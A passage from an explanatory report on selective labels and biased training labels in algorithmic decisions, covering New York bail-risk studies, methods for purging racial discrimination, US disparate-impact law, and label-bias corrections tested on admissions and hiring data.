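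Officers can also differ in skill. *Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design* gives an example with three judges who decide whether people are liable for negligence. The most accurate judge finds 95 per cent of negligent people and 5 per cent of careful people liable, and the least accurate finds 55 and 45 per cent liable. If 600 of every 1,000 people are negligent, the most accurate judge finds 59 per cent of all people liable and the least accurate finds 51 per cent liable. The most accurate judge looks harsher from her overall rate, although she is much less likely to find a careful person liable.

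The same figures would produce a badly wrong estimate in admissions. Suppose 600 of every 1,000 applicants would pass, and the skilled officer accepts 95 per cent of them and 5 per cent of the others, while the unskilled officer accepts 55 and 45 per cent. The formula gives (0.57 − 0.33) / (0.59 − 0.51) = 3, or a success rate of 300 per cent. The university could tell that something is wrong because this rate is impossible, but a smaller difference in skill could produce a wrong answer that looks plausible.

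### Testing the formula on loan applications

Chen and colleagues tested their formula on 10,459 approved home loan applications. They knew the outcome of every application, meaning whether the borrower repaid without falling seriously behind. They simulated ten loan officers, randomly assigned each application to one of them, and hid the outcomes of those the officer rejected.

The officers considered both a risk score in the records and U, the part of repayment that a model could not predict from the records. In one version of the experiment, U added the same amount to an applicant's chance of approval whichever officer she saw, so the formula was correct. In the other version, the effect of U varied between officers.

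The researchers compared a model that used the formula with one that made weaker assumptions and allowed for a range of possible success rates. For each kind of applicant, the second model calculates the lowest and highest success rates that fit every officer's records, and chooses the prediction that would do the least harm in the worst case. In the first two rows of the table above, the possible rates run from 0.52 to 0.72, so this model would correctly predict that a typical applicant in group 1 will succeed. The formula's estimate of 0.4 would lead to the opposite prediction.

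Over 50 repetitions, weighting the accepted applicants by their recorded inputs did no better than ignoring the problem, which makes sense because the officers also responded to U. Both new models had a larger advantage when U mattered more to the officers. The model that used ranges gained the most, and it did better even when the formula was correct.

Chen and colleagues suggest that this is because the formula divides one estimate by another. The result is unreliable if officers accept similar proportions of a particular type of applicant, just as it is when a lottery barely changes attendance. The ranges require only averages.

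They also ran an experiment on 10,000 simulated people with three possible outcomes, and added errors to the intermediate estimates. When the errors were largest and the formula's condition failed, the formula-based model was right 44 per cent of the time and the range-based model 53 per cent. When the errors were medium-sized and the formula was correct, the formula-based model did better, at 59 per cent compared with 56 per cent.

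These results favour the cautious model, but the officers were simulated and followed simple equations. The researchers also measured accuracy for everyone together, so the experiments do not show whether either model makes more mistakes about one group than another.

### People whom every official rejects

Comparing officials reveals little about people whom all of them would reject. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova argue in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) that such people are common, because officials try to predict the same outcome that their decisions hide. If every judge detains a certain kind of defendant as dangerous, no court will have records of what such defendants do after release.

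One proposal is to use agreement among officials as evidence. When officials consistently reject a certain kind of case, the researcher records the missing outcomes as failures. This is sensible if the officials are skilled and judge independently. But if they share a prejudice, the model reproduces it, as it would with the label DY.

The problem is extreme in medicine, where doctors may withdraw life support from a comatose patient because they do not expect her to recover, and nobody then learns whether she would have. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) notes that the usual corrections are hard to justify here, because the missing outcomes depend on the judgements that the model is supposed to support, and perhaps on things the doctors noticed but did not record. In place of the missing outcomes, the study uses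 experts' opinions of what would have happened to such patients. But if the experts are as pessimistic as the doctors who withdrew treatment, a model trained on their opinions will make equally pessimistic predictions.

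## Has correcting selected data removed discrimination in bail predictions?

New York City's bail hearings are well suited to comparing judges. Judges there release most defendants before trial, some release 85 per cent or more, and a rota largely determines which judge hears each case. Three economists have used the city's records to measure racial discrimination in risk predictions and then to try to remove it.

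In their work, misconduct means missing a court date or being arrested again before the case ends. A defendant's misconduct potential, Y*, is 1 if she would do either if released and 0 if not. The records contain Y* only for defendants who were released, so the labels are selective.

### An algorithm that never saw race

Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2021), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, trained a machine-learning model on the released defendants. Its 38 inputs covered the defendant's current charge, criminal history and age, but not race, ethnicity or gender. They then applied the model to all 595,186 cases that 268 judges had heard between November 2008 and November 2013. They assumed the city would release the 73 per cent of defendants with the lowest scores, the same share the judges had released.

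The algorithm would have released white defendants 10.4 percentage points more often than Black defendants. Some of that gap could reflect real differences in risk, so the researchers compared white and Black defendants with the same misconduct potential. The gap was still 7.9 points, 76 per cent of the original. A simpler regression model, based on a widely used bail tool, had a gap of 6.7 points.

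This measures how far the algorithm departs from equalised odds. To calculate it, the researchers needed to know how many defendants of each race would commit misconduct and how many of those the algorithm would release. The records contain neither number, so the researchers estimated both by extrapolating from the more lenient judges. The first two rows of the table come from the longer working paper version (2020), and the other two follow from the study's figures.

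| | White defendants | Black defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Would commit misconduct | 34.6% | 43.6% |
| Would commit misconduct, and the algorithm would release them | 22.6% | 21.3% |
| Share released, among those who would commit misconduct | 65% | 49% |
| Share released, among those who would not | 85% | 83% |

Almost all of the discrimination therefore concerns people who would commit misconduct. The algorithm is much more likely to recommend release for a risky white defendant than for an equally risky Black one. Among people who would behave well, the gap is small and statistically indistinguishable from zero, so a test of equal opportunity limited to them could miss the problem. The city could close the gap either by releasing more of the risky Black defendants or by detaining more of the risky white ones.

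Selective labels made little difference to the measurement. When the researchers used only released defendants, the estimated gap was 1.2 points smaller.

### Tracing the gap to the inputs

Race was not an input to the algorithm, so the gap must have come from the other inputs. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2025) show in *Building Nondiscriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* how much each input contributes to the gap when the score is linear, meaning a weighted sum of the inputs.

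Let S = 1 for Black defendants and 0 for white ones. The researchers define discrimination as the coefficient Δ in the regression

score = a + ΔS + cY* + error,

which is the average difference in score between Black and white defendants with the same misconduct potential. They run the same kind of regression for each input Zₖ:

Zₖ = mₖ + gₖS + hₖY* + error.

Here gₖ is the racial gap in that input at equal misconduct potential. If the score gives the input a weight of bₖ, then

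Δ = b₁g₁ + b₂g₂ + … .

Suppose a score has only two inputs. A previous felony conviction adds 20 points, and being over 40 subtracts 10. Among defendants with the same misconduct potential, Black defendants are 10 percentage points more likely to have a conviction, perhaps because the police searched them more often. They are also 5 percentage points more likely to be over 40.

| Input | Weight in the score | Gap at equal potential | Contribution to Δ |
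|---|---|---|---|
| Felony conviction | 20 | 0.10 | 2.0 |
| Over 40 | −10 | 0.05 | −0.5 |
| Total | | | 1.5 |

Black defendants score 1.5 points higher than equally risky white defendants. An input contributes to this gap only if it differs between the races and affects the score, and the effects of different inputs can partly cancel out.

### Three ways to remove it

The researchers prefer to purge the inputs. They subtract gₖ from each input for Black defendants, so a conviction counts as 0.9 instead of 1, and no conviction counts as −0.1 instead of 0. After this, no input differs between equally risky Black and white defendants, so no linear score built from the inputs can differ either. The researchers then fit new weights to the purged inputs.

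The gap must be calculated between defendants with the same misconduct potential. Suppose 45 per cent of Black and 35 per cent of white defendants would commit misconduct, and those who would commit it are 30 percentage points more likely to have a conviction. The overall gap in convictions is then 0.10 + 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.13. Subtracting 0.13 would equalise the average of this input, but Black defendants would then count as having fewer convictions than equally risky white defendants, and their scores on it would be 0.6 points too low. An earlier version of the paper explains that conventional purging makes this mistake.

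Alternatively, a developer can leave the inputs unchanged and choose weights whose contributions cancel out. In the example, the contributions cancel if a conviction adds 10 points and being over 40 subtracts 20, because 10 × 0.10 − 20 × 0.05 = 0. The researchers choose the most accurate weights that meet this condition, much as Centorrino and colleagues solve for a score within the fair set.

The simplest method is to subtract Δ, which is 1.5 points in the example, from every Black defendant's score. Purging both inputs would also lower every Black defendant's score by exactly 1.5 points if the original weights were kept, so the two methods differ only because purging involves fitting new weights.

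### Estimating what the detained would have done

All three methods require Y* for every defendant, including those in jail. But the regressions depend only on averages, so the researchers do not need to know what any particular detained person would have done. With 12 yes-or-no inputs, 14 averages are missing: the share of all defendants who would commit misconduct, the share who are Black and would do so, and, for each input, the share who have it and would do so.

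A judge who released everyone would reveal all 14. No judge did, so the researchers extrapolate each average to full release, as in the example of the two admissions officers. Their main estimates use a flexible curve instead of a straight line.

This requires judges to see similar defendants. Within the same courtroom, shift, day of the week and month, recorded characteristics such as criminal history did not noticeably predict whether a defendant got a lenient judge. It also requires judges to affect misconduct only by deciding whom to release, which is less certain. In the 2021 data, about 14 per cent of released defendants had paid money bail, which they would get back if they came to court. If stricter judges demanded bail more often, some of the people they released had an extra reason to appear. Arnold and colleagues cite earlier studies to support the assumption.

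### What happened in New York

The 2025 study covers 567,687 of the city's cases from the same five years, heard by 265 judges. Just over half of the defendants were Black, and the white group includes white Hispanic people. The judges released 76 per cent of white and 69 per cent of Black defendants. Among those released, 27 per cent of white and 34 per cent of Black defendants committed misconduct.

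The 12 inputs were sex, two age bands, a recent rearrest, a recent missed court date, three kinds of previous conviction and four kinds of current charge. A conventional regression fitted to released defendants gave Black defendants an average risk of 34.1 per cent and white defendants 31.1 per cent. At equal misconduct potential, Black defendants still scored 2.5 percentage points (8 per cent) higher than white defendants. Every input differed between equally risky Black and white defendants, although the evidence was weaker for drug charges, and nearly all the differences raised Black defendants' scores.

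The researchers then made two corrections. They refitted the weights using the estimated averages for everyone instead of the outcomes of released defendants, and then also purged the inputs.

| Model | Gap at equal potential, percentage points | Mean squared error, compared with conventional |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 2.5 | – |
| Corrected for selection | 2.7 | −12.5% |
| Corrected for selection and purged | 0 | −12.1% |

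Correcting for selection did not reduce discrimination, but purging removed the gap between Black defendants and equally risky white defendants. The selection correction changed what the model learned about outcomes. However, Black defendants still had more convictions than equally risky white defendants, and the model still predicted higher risk for defendants with more convictions.

### Why accuracy rose

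The final model was both fairer and more accurate than the conventional one, which the researchers call a rare "free lunch". A fairness constraint normally makes predictions less accurate, because it rules out the most accurate score.

The two benefits came from different corrections. The conventional model's weights were the best ones for the defendants whom judges had released, so it was not the most accurate score for all defendants. Its average prediction for all defendants was 32.7 per cent, whereas the 2021 estimates imply that about 39 per cent would commit misconduct. It left plenty of room for improvement, since its mean squared error of 0.24 was about what one would get by giving every defendant the same score of 39 per cent (0.39 × 0.61).

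Correcting for selection produced the whole gain in accuracy. Purging the discrimination then raised the error by about half a per cent, so a court that cared only about accuracy would stop after the first correction and keep the discrimination. But the loss of accuracy from purging was very small in this case, whichever of the three methods the researchers used.

### Did the correction really work?

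The researchers used the same estimated averages to purge the inputs and to measure the remaining gap, so the gap in the table had to be zero. This zero does not come from a test on new cases. The researchers also used these averages to calculate each model's accuracy. The selection-corrected model has the smallest possible error according to those averages, so it had to look at least as accurate as the conventional one. If the extrapolation is wrong, the real gap may not be zero and the real gain in accuracy may be smaller than 12 per cent.

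The choice of curve makes some difference. The next table shows the estimated gap at equal potential, in percentage points, before purging.

| Extrapolation | Conventional model | Corrected for selection |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible curve (main estimate) | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| Straight line | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| Quadratic | 2.7 | 4.2 |

The evidence that the conventional model discriminates is therefore strong, provided the comparison of judges is sound. The gap in the selection-corrected model and the size of the correction it needs are much less certain.

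A further experiment tests purging better, because its result was not bound to be zero. The researchers calculated the racial gaps in the inputs from released defendants alone, as a city without randomly assigned judges would have to do. They then used the estimates for all defendants to measure how much discrimination was left. The remaining gap was 0.2 points after purging, 0.4 with the adjusted weights and 0.3 with the fixed deduction. A developer in New York could therefore have removed most of the discrimination without comparing judges, but not the errors caused by selection. Arnold and colleagues leave open whether this would work elsewhere. It seems less likely to work for an employer who hires 2 per cent of applicants than for judges who release 72 per cent of defendants.

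Even with better estimates, purging guarantees a fair result only for linear scores. This is not a serious drawback in bail, where the most common tools are linear, but the 2021 algorithm was not linear. A fixed deduction would remove the average gap from any score, linear or not.

An average gap of zero can also result from opposite gaps that cancel out. Suppose 40 per cent of each race would commit misconduct. If Black defendants scored 3 points higher than white defendants among those who would commit misconduct, and 2 points lower among those who would not, Δ would be 0.4 × 3 − 0.6 × 2 = 0, but the score would violate equalised odds. Equal average scores also do not guarantee equal release rates at a particular cut-off. This mattered little in New York. At the city's actual detention rate, the conventional model would have recommended releasing Black defendants at a rate about 5 per cent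 lower than equally risky white defendants, and purging left only a small difference.

### Equal risk of what?

The method treats misconduct potential as a true measure of how defendants would behave, but police decisions help determine who gets arrested again. Suppose equal shares of Black and white defendants would commit a crime after release, and the police would arrest two thirds of the Black offenders but only half of the white ones. Suppose also that a score gives 40 points to everyone who would be rearrested and 20 to everyone else. The score passes the researchers' test because people with the same chance of rearrest get the same score. But Black offenders average 33.3 points and white offenders 30, although they behave the same way.

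Purging cannot correct this label bias. It removes the effect of heavier policing on a defendant's past record only to the extent that the policing does not also affect her future arrests.

The researchers also built separate models to predict missed court dates and rearrests. Missed court dates depend less on the police. The conventional model's gap was 1.1 points for missed court dates and 2.4 points for rearrests. About 15 per cent of released defendants missed a court date, compared with 22 per cent who were rearrested, but this explains only part of the difference. The comparison does not measure bias in policing, because each model holds its own outcome fixed. A court that distrusts arrest data could still predict only missed court dates, but it would then ignore new crimes.

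### What remains unfair

Arnold and colleagues acknowledge that their scores will still violate other definitions of fairness. One of these is predictive parity, which here requires the Black and white defendants whom the algorithm would release to have the same rate of misconduct. The 2021 estimates imply rates of about 31 per cent for Black defendants and 29 per cent for white ones. Among those it would detain, the implied rates are about 70 per cent for Black defendants and 56 per cent for white ones. By this standard, the algorithm is too lenient towards Black defendants.

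Closing the gap in release rates between Black and white defendants with the same potential for misconduct would widen this disparity, because equalised odds conflicts with predictive parity when the groups' risks differ. If an algorithm released 60 per cent of the people who would commit misconduct and 85 per cent of the others, regardless of race, 35 per cent of released Black defendants would commit misconduct, compared with 27 per cent of released white defendants.

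Which definition matters more depends partly on why the estimated risks differ. If Black defendants are rearrested more often because the police watch them more closely, the higher rate among those released is weak evidence of how they behave. If the difference reflects behaviour, a critic could fairly object that the corrected algorithm accepts more risk from one group than from the other. The bail records are not enough to determine which explanation is right, because they record arrests rather than crimes.

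### Using race to correct for race

The correction may be illegal in the United States. American law distinguishes disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of a characteristic such as race, from disparate impact, which means the unequal effect of a neutral rule. Dutch law similarly distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination. Arnold and colleagues say that a conventional score may create liability for disparate impact, because it rates Black defendants as riskier than white defendants with the same potential for misconduct. The corrected score uses race, so it may create liability for disparate treatment instead.

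Of the three methods, purging and the fixed deduction give a Black defendant a lower score than a white defendant with an identical record, which violates irrelevance in prediction. A court could not defend this by arguing that race makes the score more accurate, because purging slightly reduced accuracy once the researchers corrected for selection. The third method, adjusting the weights, uses race only when the developer designs the score. If race is not an input, two people with identical records get the same score.

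*Race-Aware Algorithms*, an article in the California Law Review, defends some such methods. It argues that courts should first ask whether a particular use of race discriminates against anyone, since the law accepts some forms of race consciousness. The use would have to meet the demanding legal test for affirmative action only if it does discriminate. This argument seems stronger for adjusted weights than for a deduction that depends on the defendant's race.

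The federal government has moved in the opposite direction. An executive order of April 2025 made it national policy to eliminate liability for disparate impact as far as possible. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed this liability from its regulations under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which forbids racial discrimination in programmes that receive federal money. The department argues in the Federal Register (*Rescinding Portions of Department of Justice Title VI Regulations*, 2025) that organisations at risk of liability for unequal outcomes will examine their results by race and then treat people differently to change those results. It also relies on Supreme Court decisions that the Constitution's equal protection clause and Title VI prohibit only intentional discrimination.

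The new rule covers state and local agencies that the department funds, according to the National Law Review's *Justice Department Erases Disparate Impact Liability from Title VI Enforcement Regulations* (2025). Intentional racial discrimination remains unlawful. The U.S. Department of Transportation has since made the same change to its regulations. These rules do not repeal other laws, such as the part of the Civil Rights Act that prohibits disparate impact in employment.

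The Justice Department has also opposed a Colorado law requiring companies to guard against algorithmic discrimination in areas such as lending, hiring and student admissions. Elon Musk's company xAI sued over the law in April 2026, and the Justice Department (2026) asked to join the case. The department argued that the law violated equal protection by making companies prevent unintentional disparate impact, and by exempting algorithms designed to increase diversity or "redress historic discrimination".

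Colorado replaced the law in May 2026, and the new version takes effect in January 2027, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026). Mills (2026) reported in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that the lawsuit was still under way in October.

An American court that uses a conventional bail score therefore now faces less federal pressure to correct it, and purging its inputs would be legally risky. Adjusting the weights looks safer, and in New York it was about as accurate. But the Justice Department's reasoning could apply to that method too, because the developer would still choose the weights to change how the score treats each race.

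## What can be done when the past decision itself is the training label?

The New York bail records at least showed what released defendants went on to do. A university's records may show only whom its committee accepted, as at St George's and the University of Texas, so a model that accurately predicts the committee's decisions will copy any unfairness in them.

Developers often add a fairness constraint, but a constraint that treats the past decisions as correct can leave their unfairness fully in place. A model that copies every past decision satisfies equalised odds, because in both groups it accepts everyone the committee accepted and nobody the committee refused.

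Statistical parity does not refer to the label, but the model still uses the label to choose whom to accept. Suppose half the applicants from each type of school deserve a place, and the committee judged private-school applicants correctly but treated public-school applicants less well if they had a job during term.

| Public-school applicants | Number | Share the committee accepted |
|---|---|---|
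| Strong, no job | 30 | 90% |
| Strong, with a job | 20 | 10% |
| Weak, no job | 50 | 20% |

To satisfy statistical parity, the university must accept 50 of these 100 applicants. A model trained on the committee's decisions will choose the 30 strong applicants without jobs and then 20 of the weak ones. The university now accepts applicants from both types of school at the same rate, but it accepts none of the strong applicants with jobs.

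### When a constraint does correct the label

A constraint works better if the committee's unfair refusals were random. Suppose half of each group have grades above a certain line. Two thirds of the applicants above the line deserve a place, and one third of those below it do, so the best rule is to accept everyone above the line. But if the committee refused 40 per cent of the deserving public-school applicants at random, it accepted only 40 per cent of the public-school applicants above the line (0.6 × 2/3). An ordinary model with a cut-off of one half will therefore refuse every public-school applicant.

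Equal opportunity, which compares only people with a favourable label, prevents this. Because the refusals were random, the public-school applicants whom the committee accepted are typical of all those who deserved a place. Two thirds of them are above the line, the same share as among accepted private-school applicants, so the best rule satisfies the constraint. To satisfy it, a model that refused every public-school applicant would have to refuse every private-school applicant too. If the groups are the same size, its decisions would differ from the committee's more often than the best rule's do.

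Equalised odds fails in this example because it also compares acceptance rates among the people the committee refused, who include many deserving public-school applicants. The best rule would accept 43 per cent of the refused public-school applicants and 33 per cent of the refused private-school applicants, so it would appear unfair by this measure.

*Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) proves a general version of this result. With enough data, a model constrained to satisfy equal opportunity recovers the best rule even from badly biased labels, if the advantaged group is large enough and the true labels are not too noisy. The proof assumes that equal shares of both groups deserve the favourable decision and that the best rule has the same error rate in each group.

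They also assume that every deserving member of the disadvantaged group was equally likely to be unfairly refused. This is the least plausible assumption, and it is false for the committee that turned away applicants with jobs. Most of the people it accepted had no job, so a model could satisfy equal opportunity without accepting anyone with a job.

### Giving some past decisions more weight

A developer can also leave the labels alone and change how much each record counts in training. *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning* (Jiang and Nachum, 2019) assumes that past decision-makers tried to be accurate, so the recorded labels are as close to the true ones as the decision-makers' degree of bias allows. If the true labels satisfy statistical parity and closeness is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the bias multiplies the odds of acceptance for everyone in a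 group by the same factor.

Suppose the committee's bias halved the odds of acceptance for public-school applicants. Applicants with a 40 per cent chance of deserving a place have odds of 2 to 3, so the committee accepted them with odds of 1 to 3, or 25 per cent of the time. To undo the bias, the developer counts each accepted public-school applicant twice. Of every 100 of these applicants, the 25 accepted now count as 50 and the 75 refused still count as 75. The weighted share accepted is 50 / 125, or 40 per cent.

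The developer does not know the factor in advance, so Jiang and Nachum's algorithm trains a model, checks whether it satisfies the constraint, adjusts the weights and retrains it, a fixed number of times. The method therefore relies on the correct labels satisfying the constraint. If 50 per cent of private-school applicants and 40 per cent of public-school applicants really deserve a place, aiming for statistical parity will overcorrect.

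They tested the method on images of handwritten digits after changing the labels of a random 20 per cent of the training images to "2".

| Training method | Accuracy on correct labels |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training on the corrupted labels | 88.2% |
| Adjusting the model's outputs afterwards | 89.8% |
| Adding the constraint to the training | 94.1% |
| Reweighting | 96.2% |
| Ordinary training on the correct labels | 97.9% |

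This recovery is impressive, but the researchers gave the algorithm the correct share of 2s (10 per cent), and a university rarely knows what share of each group deserved a place. On five standard fairness datasets, reweighting usually violated the constraint least. But those datasets do not include the correct labels, so the results do not show that the method recovered them.

Multiplying the odds by a single factor is also the wrong correction for some kinds of prejudice. Suppose the committee refused 40 per cent of deserving public-school applicants, regardless of their records. The developer would then need to multiply the odds by 2.3 for applicants with a 50 per cent chance of deserving a place, and by 7.7 for those with a 90 per cent chance.

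### Estimating the decision people deserved

Zhang, Ying and Miao (2026), in *Identifying the desert decision rule to assess and achieve fairness*, model such refusals directly. They treat the past decision D as an imperfect measurement of Y\*, which here means the decision a person deserved (hence "desert" in the title). Because nobody observes Y\*, they need assumptions about how it differs from D.

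One approach assumes that applicants with the same recorded inputs deserve the same treatment regardless of group. It also assumes that the past decision-making committee made mistakes in only one direction in each group. The committee may have refused deserving applicants from the disadvantaged group and accepted undeserving ones from the advantaged group, but never the reverse. Economists and statisticians call this one-sided misclassification.

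Finally, they need a variable W, similar to an instrument, that helps predict who deserves a place but does not affect how often the committee treats people unfairly. Suppose W = 1 for applicants who passed an optional exam, and 50 per cent of them deserve a place, compared with 30 per cent of the others. Suppose also that the committee refuses 40 per cent of deserving public-school applicants and accepts 10 per cent of undeserving private-school applicants, whether or not an applicant passed the exam.

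| | Deserve a place | Accepted, private school | Accepted, public school |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the exam | 50% | 55% | 30% |
| Did not pass | 30% | 37% | 18% |

The university sees only the last two columns. Among public-school applicants, the acceptance rate is 30/18, or 5/3, times as high for those who passed as for the rest. Unfair refusals reduce both rates by the same proportion, so deserving applicants are also 5/3 times as common among those who passed. Among private-school applicants, the refusal rate is 45/63, or 5/7, times as high for those who passed as for the rest, so by the same reasoning undeserving applicants are 5/7 times as common among those who passed. The only deserved rates that fit both ratios are 50 per cent for those who passed and 30 per cent for the rest.

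The general formula combines the two ratios. Let μₛw be the acceptance rate for people with S = s and W = w, where S = 1 for private schools, and let q₁ and q₀ be the shares who deserve a place with W = 1 and W = 0. Then, among people whose other inputs are the same,

q₁ = μ₀₁(μ₁₁ − μ₁₀) / [μ₀₁(1 − μ₁₀) − μ₀₀(1 − μ₁₁)].

The formula for q₀ has μ₀₀ in place of the μ₀₁ at the start of the numerator. In the example, the denominator is 0.30 × 0.63 − 0.18 × 0.45 = 0.108. This gives q₁ = 0.30 × 0.18 / 0.108 = 0.5 and q₀ = 0.18 × 0.18 / 0.108 = 0.3, which are the correct rates.

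### How the assumptions can fail

If self-selection means that people in different groups with the same inputs are not equally deserving, the formula can indicate discrimination where there is none. Suppose the committee is perfectly fair, but private-school applicants have more support at home, which the records do not include. Of the applicants who passed the exam, 60 per cent from private schools and 50 per cent from public schools deserve a place. Of those who did not pass, 40 per cent from private schools and 30 per cent from public schools do. The formula will wrongly indicate that the committee unfairly refused 10 per cent of deserving public-school applicants and unfairly accepted 10 per cent of undeserving private-school applicants.

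The formula can also give the wrong split between unfair refusals and unfair acceptances. In the original example, suppose passing the exam protects deserving public-school applicants, so the committee refuses only 20 per cent of those who passed but still refuses 40 per cent of those who did not. The formula will then estimate unfair refusals at 5 per cent and unfair acceptances at 22 per cent, although the true rate of unfair acceptances is still 10 per cent.

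Zhang and colleagues give some checks. For example, the advantaged group's acceptance rate must be at least as high as the other group's at each value of W, and W must shift both groups' rates in the same direction. Both misleading examples pass every check.

Small departures from one-sided misclassification cause smaller errors in the estimates. If the committee also accepted 5 per cent of undeserving public-school applicants, the estimated rates would be 54 and 36 per cent instead of 50 and 30. But committees misjudge applicants of every kind, so an institution should expect some error of this sort.

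### Simulations and invented job applicants

Zhang and colleagues compared their method with four others in 1,000 simulations. The table gives the results for samples of 4,000 people. Each figure is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen person with the favourable decision above one without it, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Method | Deserved decision | Recorded decision |
|---|---|---|
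| Deserved-decision model | 0.820 | 0.606 |
| Jiang and Nachum's reweighting | 0.795 | 0.676 |
| Deleting the sensitive attribute | 0.766 | 0.628 |
| Constraint removing the attribute's average effect | 0.735 | 0.628 |
| Ordinary prediction | 0.603 | 0.772 |

The ordinary model was the best at predicting the committee's decisions, so a university that chose a model by its accuracy on past decisions would have chosen it, even though it was the worst at predicting what people deserved. Deleting the sensitive attribute produced most of the improvement, but it would help less if other inputs revealed that attribute.

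These simulated data satisfied all the model's assumptions. When 10 per cent of decisions also went wrong in the directions the model rules out, its score fell only to 0.803 and was still the highest. However, its 95 per cent confidence intervals for total unfairness contained the true value only 84 per cent of the time.

Zhang and colleagues also reanalysed a 2004 experiment in which Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers 4,870 invented résumés under names that sounded Black or White. Employers called back 9.65 per cent of the applicants with White-sounding names and 6.45 per cent of those with Black-sounding names. Zhang and colleagues estimate that 1.61 per cent of all decisions were undeserved, with a confidence interval from 0.85 to 2.36 per cent.

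This estimate adds little to the original result. Bertrand and Mullainathan assigned the names at random, so the two groups were equally deserving. If mistakes go in only one direction in each group, the gap of 3.2 percentage points is the rate of undeserved refusals in one group plus the rate of undeserved callbacks in the other. With groups of equal size, the overall share of undeserved decisions must be half the gap, or 1.6 per cent, whatever W is.

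The model attributes most of the unfairness to employers refusing Black applicants and almost none to their favouring White ones. For a cluster of between 100 and 200 résumés, nearly all sent to employers hiring sales representatives, it estimates that employers refused about 60 per cent of deserving Black applicants.

These details depend on W, for which Zhang and colleagues used a rating of the résumé's quality, high or low. They argue that the rating could not affect discrimination because employers never saw it, but employers did see the résumés. If the other inputs include everything relevant on a résumé, the rating should not help predict who deserved a callback. If they omit something relevant, employers still saw it and might have discriminated less against applicants who had it. The estimates for sales jobs are therefore a reason to look more closely at those employers, but weaker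 evidence of how many deserving applicants they refused.

If employers did not unfairly favour White applicants, the deserved decision is the one they made about people with White-sounding names. A developer could then train a model only on the decisions about White applicants and use it for everyone.

### A master's programme with injected bias

Real applications contain essays, letters and CVs, which developers usually convert into embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model computes from a text, so that similar texts get similar numbers. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) studies the effect of combining embeddings with biased labels.

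The researchers used 1,112 applications to a large master's programme in public policy for 2025–26. Admissions officers had scored each applicant from 4 to 20, with most scores between 10 and 17. The researchers treated these scores as correct, then created biased labels by adding b points on average to each man's score and subtracting b points on average from each woman's, with b ranging from 0 to 2.5.

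Models trained on these labels used about 1,000 inputs, mostly embeddings of the CVs, essays, letters and transcripts. Gender was not an input, but another model could predict it from the embeddings. Given one randomly chosen man and one randomly chosen woman, it correctly identified which was which 99.6 per cent of the time.

To measure the bias, the researchers used language models to write a male and a female version of each application. They changed names, pronouns, titles and references such as membership of a fraternity or sorority. If the injected bias depends only on gender, the average advantage of the male version is

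advantage = advantage with unbiased labels + 2b × change in the predicted probability that the applicant is a man.

The change in probability was 0.912, so the model reproduced more than 90 per cent of the injected gap of 2b. With unbiased labels, the male version scored 0.67 points lower than the female version. The formula for men's advantage is therefore 2b × 0.912 − 0.67, which gives 1.15 points when b = 1. The measured advantages matched the formula almost perfectly.

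The researchers then imagined that the programme admitted the top 20 per cent of applicants. As b rose, the share of women among those admitted fell, to almost zero at b = 2.5. The admitted students' average true score also fell, because less qualified men replaced more qualified women.

### Why hiding gender does not solve the problem

One common remedy, orthogonalisation, changes the embeddings until they contain no information about gender. The programme must then admit men and women in proportion to their numbers among the applicants. If women make up half of the applicants but 60 per cent of the best ones, this will exclude some of the best women. Isley and colleagues rejected the method for this reason without testing it, and added that American courts might consider it illegal balancing.

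Redaction removes signs of gender, for example by replacing "she" with "they", before the language model computes the embeddings. Even after redaction, a model could still distinguish a man from a woman with a probability of 81.2 per cent. Models trained on the redacted applications could therefore still reproduce part of the bias.

Marginalisation scores the male and female versions of each application and averages the two, so changing the apparent gender of an application doesn't change its score. But the models trained this way admitted substantially fewer women, and a less academically prepared class, than the best method in the study.

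The cause seems to be the 0.67-point advantage women had even with unbiased labels. This advantage almost disappeared when the researchers added better information about applicants' academic records. The embeddings probably lacked information about something that the officers valued and that was more common among the women, so the model used gender as a substitute for it. Averaging removed the substitute without adding the missing information, and qualified women lost points. An algorithm can therefore pass a paired-application test and still be unfair.

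### What a rubric achieves

The method that worked best used a rubric based on what the programme was looking for. The researchers drew it up with the admissions staff, and it had 396 features: 335 about academic performance, 39 about letters of recommendation, 14 about essays and 8 about work history. OpenAI's GPT-5 models then scored every application on each feature, and the researchers trained a model on these scores instead of the embeddings.

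At every level of injected bias b, changing an applicant's apparent gender made almost no difference to this model's predictions, and the model admitted the class with the best gender balance and the highest true scores of any method tested.

A model with both the rubric features and the embeddings predicted the biased labels more accurately but the true scores less accurately, because the extra information helped it learn the bias.

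Some bias can still enter through the weights on the rubric features. Suppose half the applicants are women, and 60 per cent of women and 40 per cent of men have worked in public service. If b = 1, applicants with this experience lose 0.2 points on average and the others gain 0.2, so a model that uses only this feature will set the weight on public service 0.4 points too low. This lowers women's average score relative to men's by only 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 points, whereas a model that also used gender would lower it by 2 points. The bias would be greater if the rubric contained many features strongly related to gender.

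The experiment favoured the rubric in two ways. First, the researchers designed the rubric with the programme's own staff and then used the officers' scores as the truth, so any prejudice in the staff's criteria, such as overvaluing famous universities, would count as merit. Second, the injected bias depended only on gender. An officer who undervalued the jobs or courses that women tend to choose would bias the weights directly, and removing gender from the inputs would not prevent this.

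A good rubric also takes a lot of work. Isley and colleagues observed admissions meetings, read the programme's guidelines and checked the language models' scores by hand.

### When to drop an input

The rubric worked partly because it left information out. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues had already shown that dropping an input can improve predictions of the true outcome. It does so when, among people whose other inputs are the same, the input is related to the label but is either unrelated to the true outcome or related to it in the opposite direction. The proof assumes that the input enters the prediction linearly.

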